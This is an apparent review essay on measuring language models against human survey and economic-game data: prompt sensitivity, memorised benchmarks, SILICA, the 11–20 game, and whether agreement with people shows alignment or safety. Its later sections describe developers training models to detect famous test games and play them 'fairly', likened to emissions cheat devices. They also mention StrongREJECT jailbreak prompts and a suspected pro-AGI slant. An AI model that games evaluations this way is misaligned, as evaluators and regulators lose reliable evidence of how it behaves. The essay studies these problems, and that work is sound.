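Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark separates changes of form from changes of content. Changes of form present the same information differently, for example by describing a player's personality in a table instead of a sentence. Changes of content alter what the players know or how they play, for example by making them selfish, labelling the two actions "acting fairly" and "exploiting", or having them reason step by step. Changes of form significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), and changes of content in 56 of 111 (50%).

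Models that respond mostly to content are behaving sensibly, since a selfish player should act differently from a generous one. But form also had some large effects. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 points. A researcher who used only the reversed order would have described Qwen3 14B as mostly selfish.

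The comparisons that showed no significant change are weaker evidence, because most of the altered conditions had only ten runs. The content changes are also rather mixed, since they include a lower temperature and a larger group of players, which are features of the experiment more than of the message.

### People respond to wording too

People's answers also depend on wording, so sensitivity to it doesn't by itself make a model different from people. In the dictator games that Capraro and colleagues collected, changing a single verb changed people's generosity severalfold. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects people but consider models clearly more unstable, although they didn't test their ten wordings on people.

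Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared how consistently models and people answer questions about values. They used GPT-4 to write questions on subjects such as euthanasia and women's rights. With rewordings and translations, the set had over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They tested whether models, most of them with at least 34 billion parameters, answered consistently across rewordings, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and free answers. The large models were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. Like people, models with post-training were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights.

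The comparison on rewordings, if anything, favoured people, because each participant saw all the rewordings of a question and could try to answer them the same way, whereas a model saw each wording separately, with no memory of its other answers. The models were mostly larger than those that Röttger and colleagues tested for rewording, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

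However, a habit of saying yes could explain some of the consistency. On uncontroversial American topics, "yes" expressed support in 94% of the questions, compared with 65% on controversial ones. A model that always said yes would therefore look much more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, and perfectly consistent across rewordings.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, also found that stability varies by subject and model. Some positions changed when they altered the prompt and others never did. Grok 3 mini changed its position least and Mistral 7B most.

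A model can also be as sensitive as people to how a question is presented, but react to different features of it. People tend to favour the early options when they read a list and the late ones when they hear it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured the option labelled A even when it wasn't listed first. To show that a model responds to wording as people do, researchers have to make the same change for both and compare the effects.

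### Remembered surveys and games

The surveys and games with the best human data are also the most likely to be in a model's training data. Their questionnaires, national percentages, game instructions and typical results all appear in papers and textbooks. According to Didenko and colleagues, researchers have found signs that the Portrait Values Questionnaire is in models' training data. Memory of this material can distort a comparison with people. A model will look human if it recalls how people behaved, and more rational than people if it recalls the textbook solution.

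Researchers can change the payoffs in a game so that a remembered answer is no longer right. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and it uses newly generated payoffs instead. Showing models solved examples cut their success rate on two-player, two-action games from 34% to 10%, which suggests that they copied the pattern of the examples instead of working out the new game.

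Surveys have no payoffs to alter, but researchers can change the details of the questions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) takes a pair of questions about whether two American politicians are honest and substitutes Tony Blair and Gordon Brown for the politicians. This keeps the structure of the questions, and the published American percentages no longer apply. Writing new questions gives more protection against memorised answers but loses the tested wording. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Ahmad in which restoring a survey's original wording reduced the noise in the most unstable item by about a third.

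### When refusing an offer pays 40 points

In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing, so a player who wants the most points should refuse every offer below 40. A player who repeats the usual human behaviour refuses only offers below about a third of the 100 points.

| Offer | Points for accepting | Points for refusing | Player who follows the payoffs | Player who repeats the human habit |
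|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 37 | 37 | 40 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 45 | 45 | 40 | Accepts | Accepts |

Only offers between roughly 30 and 40 points distinguish the two players. At first, each model responded to offers from a copy of itself, and seven of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could assess never faced an offer in that range. He therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of payoffs. The table shows how the highest offer that each model refused changed when the payoffs rewarded refusal.

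| Change in refusals | Models |
|---|---|
| Refused offers up to 37 and accepted the rest | R1-Distill |
| Refused higher offers than before | Qwen3 14B (up to 33, previously 25); Qwen2.5 7B (up to 40, previously 33) |
| Refused fewer offers than before | Qwen2.5 14B (up to 10, previously 33); Mistral 7B (up to 45, previously 50) |
| Kept the same limit | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen3 4B |
| Had no limit before, then refused offers up to 30 | Qwen3 32B |
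| Had no clear limit when refusing paid 40 | Qwen3 8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill, the small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as following the payoffs. Qwen2.5 7B arguably did too, since accepting an offer of 40 points paid the same as refusing it. Qwen3 32B is the clearest case of memory. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have paid more, so its new limit matched the human one rather than the most profitable one.

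Most of the other models followed neither the payoffs nor the human habit. Qwen3 8B accepted everything, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. In this experiment, memorisation was less of a problem than models that didn't respond to the payoffs. An average refusal rate would hide the difference, because a model that refuses everything will often be right by accident when refusing earns more points.

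Evidence of memory was clearer in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earned more points. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of last rounds. People tend to defect at the end of the ordinary game, but in this version defecting could only lose points.

In the naming game, a shared list order made a real process of reaching agreement look like memory of a known solution. Six models agreed on a name almost at once when every player saw the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list for each player, most models still agreed, but they needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many interactions.

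### The 11–20 game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses the 11–20 game partly because it is less famous than other games of strategy. If you ask for 20, you get 20 for certain. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which pays 19 plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less, or 39. If you expect the other player to have worked this out, your best request is 18, and so on. Each number below 20 represents one more step of reasoning. In the original experiment with 108 people, the most common request was 17.

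Gao and colleagues had eight models, now several generations old, play the 11–20 game 1,000 times each. Most of the models chose 19 or 20, and none matched the human distribution. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the better-known two-thirds guessing game. To test whether memory could explain the difference, Gao and colleagues had each model write out the instructions of both games 100 times. The models wrote the guessing game's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time but almost never got the 11–20 game's instructions right.

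The result fits memorisation but doesn't prove it. Some models got the rules of the 11–20 game wrong, and both Claude 3 models treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one more than the other. A model that gets the rules wrong will do badly even if it can reason several steps ahead. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o's choices statistically match people's, but the training data consisted of the published choices and reasons, so the fine-tuning had effectively given the model a memory of the experiment.

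Gao and colleagues also changed the game so that asking for 20 earned the bonus if the other player asked for 11. People then chose 19 more often, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played exactly as before. This is stronger evidence against using those models in place of people than the original mismatch, because the models didn't react to a change that people reacted to.

The 11–20 game is a less safe test than it was, because its results now also appear in papers about language models. In SILICA, the distance between Qwen3 models' choices and people's fell from 0.64 of the scale for the smallest model to 0.06 for the largest. Larger models may reason more like people, or they may remember more of their training data.

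*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against memorisation as a general explanation. In its tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models adjusted to unfamiliar opponents in matches they could not have memorised. However, a model could do this by following a remembered strategy such as tit-for-tat, so good play doesn't establish that it calculated its moves.

### Checks for a sound study

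Researchers should present the options in more than one order. Five options have 120 possible orders, but rotating the list puts each option in each position once and takes only five versions. If money is short, it is usually better spent on varying the order than on repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that multiple-choice answers hardly varied over five runs, but this shows only that a model's answers are stable when the prompt stays the same.

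A study that averages answers over different option orders should also report how often the answer changes with the order, because averaging makes a model that always picks the first of two options look evenly divided between them.

Studies also need to vary the wording. They can include several rewordings that people have confirmed mean the same thing, some reversed statements, and versions with and without a neutral option. Where possible, some people should answer the altered versions too. Gao and colleagues recommend checking that a model's behaviour changes when, and only when, people's behaviour does.

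To test for memory, researchers can ask the model to write out the survey or the rules of the game. A model that succeeds may be relying on memory when it answers or plays, but failure doesn't rule this out. In SILICA, a model's ability to recognise a game didn't predict how it played. A better test is to change the payoffs so that memory and calculation lead to different choices, and to make sure that every model faces those choices.

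With so many possible prompts, a researcher could keep trying until one gave the desired result. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend registering the design in advance. A report should also give the exact model version and run dates, because Gao and colleagues found small but significant changes when they repeated their experiment at different times.

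## Whether agreement with people amounts to alignment

Researchers often treat a model's agreement with people as a sign that it is aligned, meaning that it acts as it should by some stated standard. UT Austin (2025), for example, describes an ethics benchmark on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9 and Llama 3.1 scored 75.8. It reports that Llama deviated most from human moral intuitions, and it presents the benchmark as a guide towards more aligned systems. The benchmark can serve as such a guide only if human intuitions are the right standard for a model.

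Part of the confusion arises because "alignment" has more than one meaning. Wightman and colleagues point out that some researchers use the word for the result of training a model on human preferences, while others define it as agreement with people. Under the second definition, a model with a high agreement score is aligned, but researchers dispute whether the score is also evidence that the model behaves well.

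### The case for using people as the yardstick

Many people ask the same few models for advice, and developers also build these models into systems such as content moderation, where users can't see them. Wightman and colleagues argue that a model's values carry over into the tasks it performs. If a model's answers are consistently closer to those of rich and educated people, other people have reason to want to know. Value surveys are a good way to find out because their questions and human answers are public, so a critic or a government can repeat the test on each new version without relying on the developer's account of its intentions.

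*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) turns this argument into a proposal for regulators. Its benchmark, now called SAIA, would regularly put World Values Survey questions to widely used models, each from several perspectives, and compare the answers with those of people in different countries. According to a June 2026 post about the project, *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, regulators could then ask a company whether its system is aligned with the values of a particular country. The framework is not yet fully operational.

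In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose testing models' behaviour instead of their stated values. An accredited evaluator would have a model play games for which economists already have human results, vary the payoffs and roles, and estimate the model's preferences from its choices. The games would depend on the model's job. A trust game would test whether a model that looks after money returns it when keeping it pays more, and a repeated pricing game would test whether a model that sets prices drifts towards monopoly levels.

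Under the lighter version of the scheme, a developer that passed these tests, documented them and disclosed how it rewards the model in training would get a "safe harbour". If the model later caused harm, courts would presume that the developer had not been negligent unless someone proved otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certificates. Each certificate would cover one model version with a particular system prompt, set of tools and purpose, and would lapse if any of these changed.

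Chen and colleagues use human results as a point of comparison and don't claim that a model should copy people. A public body would decide what each use of a model requires. This approach is attractive because it turns a vague demand for fairness into a number that citizens and courts can argue about.

### Checking the safety claim

Chen and colleagues also report that retraining a model on a formal theory of preferences made it safer in situations unrelated to games. The evidence comes from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, who retrained GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They used 400 solved examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They trained a "rational" version to maximise its own expected payoff, and a "moral" version to maximise

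(1 − *κ*) × (own expected payoff) + *κ* × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy),

with *κ* = 0.5. The second term represents Kant's idea that you should act only in ways you could want everyone to act. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 65 points each, and that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. A selfish second player who sees cooperation defects to get the 90. If everybody cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, a player equally likely to have either role would average 50 points. If everybody cooperated in both roles, each would get 65, so a player with a high enough *κ* returns cooperation.

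The main safety figures in the essay by Chen and colleagues match the study. On StrongREJECT, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.84, close to the 0.88 of OpenAI's o1. With 100 prompts, a rise that large is very unlikely to be chance. The retrained model also answered 96% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 92% for GPT-4o, so it had not just learned to refuse. The study describes this as a gain of 8 percentage points, but it is 4. Several other claims in the essay don't match the February 2026 version of the study.

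| Subject | Essay | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's guilt parameter (people: 0.24) | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's envy parameter (people: 0.16) | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o's *κ* (people: 0.10) | Indistinguishable from zero | 0.05, significantly above zero |
| Other models | Similar to GPT-4o | o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperate |
| GPT-4o's prices when told to protect profits | Sometimes above the monopoly price | Average 1.84, never above the monopoly price of 1.93 |
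| The rational version's prices with the same prompt | At the monopoly price | Average 1.73 |

The essay may rely on a different version of the study. The differences still matter for a proposal to certify models by their estimated parameters, because GPT-4o's estimated envy is close to the human level in one document and about a quarter of that level in the other.

The essay also states that the moral version matched human moral judgements about self-driving cars more closely than the other two did. But when the study compares average answers to 12 questions about such cars, ordinary GPT-4o is closest to people on six, the moral version on three and the rational version on one, and all three tie on the other two.

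The safety result has two gaps. The essay credits the moral version, but the study says only that "the fine-tuned model" was tested for safety, without specifying which version. The study also had no control version, such as GPT-4o retrained on 400 arithmetic problems in the same step-by-step format, so the improvement could come from practice at careful reasoning or some other side effect of retraining.

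Lu and colleagues trained the moral version on an explicit standard that most people don't meet. Its estimated *κ* was 0.41, four times the human figure, and it returned cooperation 89% of the time, compared with 31% for people. So even if it became safer, this wouldn't show that agreement with people makes a model safe.

### What people do and what they approve of

People give away about 28 of 100 points in the dictator game, but they think giving half is most appropriate. A score based on agreement with people's behaviour would rank a model that gives 28 higher than one that gives 50, although the same people would think better of the second model.

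The trust game shows the problem more clearly. In the human experiment that Lu and colleagues use for comparison, the second player could either share the money entrusted to them or keep it all. The 112 participants kept it all about two thirds of the time, and GPT-4o did so 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues propose this game as a test of honesty in looking after other people's money. A model that kept the money as often as people did would be unfit to look after it, so a useful certificate would have to require the model to behave differently from people.

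People's judgements are a better standard than their behaviour, but a majority can approve of something wrong. Players in some of Herrmann and colleagues' groups punished generosity, and in one country nearly all respondents to the World Values Survey considered homosexuality unjustifiable. Under SAIA, a regulator there could ask a company to explain why its model is so tolerant. Most supporters of the benchmark would probably not want the company to make the model less tolerant.

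Supporters could reply that somebody has to set the standard, and that a few companies in California and China have no better claim to do so than the people who live with their products. Saying that the companies' values are simply correct would be a poor answer. But the reply is a reason to ask the public how models should behave, whereas the World Values Survey asks respondents for their own views. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality may still not want a chatbot to lecture a gay teenager.

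### Acting on someone else's behalf

An assistant that divides money for a user has a different role from a person who divides their own. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a paper from January 2026, tested whether people judge the two differently, with 2,658 participants from Britain and the United States. In the British experiment, participants rated how socially appropriate each of 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game would be. Half rated a person's choices, and the other half rated those of a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what people believe others find appropriate.

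Although the even split remained the norm, participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model made them than when a person did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.18 for a gift of £3 and 0.21 for a gift of £4. People would therefore disapprove more of a model that copied their average gift than of a person who gave the same amount. For gifts of £8 or more, the ratings did not reliably differ.

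Some of this may be disapproval of delegating the decision at all, because even the equal split lost 0.20 when it came from a model. That can't explain all of it, because the most generous gifts did not lose as much.

The American experiment used the ultimatum game and asked how appropriate it is to refuse an offer. Participants found it no less appropriate for a model to refuse on someone's behalf than for a person to refuse. They found it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half when a model made it than when a person did. The researchers suggest that such offers seem unfair to the person the model is acting for. If they are right, a model can be too generous with its user's money, and a benchmark that counts every extra point given away as a sign of good values would not detect this. A norm for models that decide alone also needn't apply when users tell the model how to divide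 the money.

Cooperation can also be a fault in some roles. In Lu and colleagues' pricing game, two copies of GPT-4o that were told to protect long-run profits charged an average of 1.84, above the competitive price of 1.47. Each firm gained from the other's high price, while customers paid more.

### Majorities and minorities

Suppose 70% of a country's people think euthanasia should be legal and 30% think it should not. A model that always supports legalisation agrees with the majority but never expresses the minority's view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could take account of such disagreement.

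| Kind of pluralism | What the model does when asked about euthanasia | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the range of reasonable positions in one reply | Read its replies and check which positions they include |
| Steerable | Answers from a particular perspective, such as a Catholic one, when asked to | Compare its answers under persona prompts with those of the group |
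| Distributional | Supports legalisation in 70% of runs and opposes it in 30% | Compare its response distribution with the population's |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. This kind of pluralism suits an adviser best, but somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and a survey measures only how popular they are. Steerable pluralism serves users who want help thinking within their own tradition. It needs limits, because a model that adopted any perspective on request would adopt the perspective of a violent extremist.

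Comparing whole distributions rewards distributional pluralism. This is useful for simulating a population, but it is strange in an adviser because two people with the same problem could get opposite recommendations by chance. A model that always gives the same balanced answer can therefore score badly on Wasserstein distance and still serve minorities better than one that matches the population exactly.

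Wightman and colleagues argue that developers need to know which groups current models match least before they can build models for a diverse population. Agreement scores are a good way to find those groups, but they don't show which kind of pluralism would help them.

### Training for the test

Once a benchmark carries legal or commercial rewards, developers have a reason to train for it. Lu and colleagues' rational version of GPT-4o, trained to maximise only its own payoff, shows how misleading a single figure could then be. Retraining lowered its estimated guilt from 0.61 to 0.22, close to the human figure of 0.24. If a certificate had required human-like guilt, ordinary GPT-4o would have failed and the rational version would have passed. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, the rational version always cooperated when it moved first and never returned the other player's cooperation, whereas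 people cooperated first about 30% of the time and returned cooperation about as often.

The rational version wasn't consistently selfish either. In one set of payoffs, it estimated that the second player would cooperate 50% of the time if it cooperated first and 47% if it defected. By those estimates, cooperating was worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5 points and defecting was worth 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 ≈ 50, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be due to their selection of training examples, many of which rewarded cooperating first.

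Chen and colleagues expect some developers to cheat, for instance by adding software that recognises famous games and plays them fairly. They would keep the exact payoffs and descriptions secret until the test. They also note that cheating can be detected when a model plays "fairly" whatever the payoffs. They would treat deliberate test detection like the devices that carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests.

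Secret payoffs protect against memorised answers, but a developer could train on thousands of invented games until its model reacted sensibly to any payoffs. The model would then pass without relying on memorised answers, and the evaluator still wouldn't know how it behaves with a real client's money. Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to estimate it, so they would also require tests in simulations of the model's intended job, and the evaluation would depend mostly on those tests.

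Surveys are easier to train for, because the questions and the national averages are public. A model's score may also improve without much else changing, as happened in Nie and colleagues' experiment on conformity.

### When a model disagrees with people

A low agreement score can also be misleading. A developer may want its model to be more generous than people, more careful with entrusted money and less prone to stereotypes, and success at any of these would lower the model's agreement with human behaviour. But a model can also differ from people because it is biased in ways that serve the developer.

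The study behind SAIA raised this suspicion. Around New Year 2024, Bojić and colleagues asked seven models, all now old, 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match human abilities across many fields. The questions included how excited respondents were about AGI and how much they trusted it. On a scale where 5 is most favourable, the models' average scores ranged from 3.32 to 4.12, while three groups of people averaged 2.97. GPT-4 scored highest, and its developer, OpenAI, has the stated mission of building AGI.

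According to the post about the project, a student observed that commercial models seemed more favourable than open ones, but the study didn't demonstrate deliberate manipulation. The scores don't really support the student's observation. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 4.11, almost the same as GPT-4, while Google's Bard scored lowest. The human groups were also a weak reference population. The researchers reached these 337 people, most of them Serbian, through two university networks and a community of futurists.

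A better test for a slant changes only whose interests are at stake, as Betley and colleagues did when they swapped the two employers in their career-advice experiment. This comparison needs no human respondents, because the model's answers in the reversed situation are the baseline.

Developers could publish in advance where they want a model to differ from people. Outsiders could then tell intended differences from accidental ones, though they might still object to the intended ones.

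### What each kind of result can support

Comparisons with people can support four kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Representation: the model's stated views are closer to one group's than to another's | Default answers compared with representative samples of both groups |
| Prediction: the model can forecast what people will say or do | Accurate forecasts for people and questions that were not in its training data |
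| Disposition: the model tends to act in a certain way | Choices that survive rewording, respond sensibly to payoffs and recur in other tasks |
| Safety: the model is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use | Tests in realistic versions of that use, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |

Wightman and colleagues' results support a claim about how well models represent people's views in Europe, and SAIA could support similar claims about other countries if it used good samples. Neither can support a claim about safety, because a model could share a population's views exactly and still leak its users' data. Games can help support a claim about a model's disposition if the same tendency appears outside the games.

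Assessing a model's safety often doesn't require comparing it with people. The StrongREJECT result is evidence that one retrained version of GPT-4o resisted 100 harmful prompts much better than the original did. That evidence doesn't depend on measurements of how much guilt people feel in a trust game.
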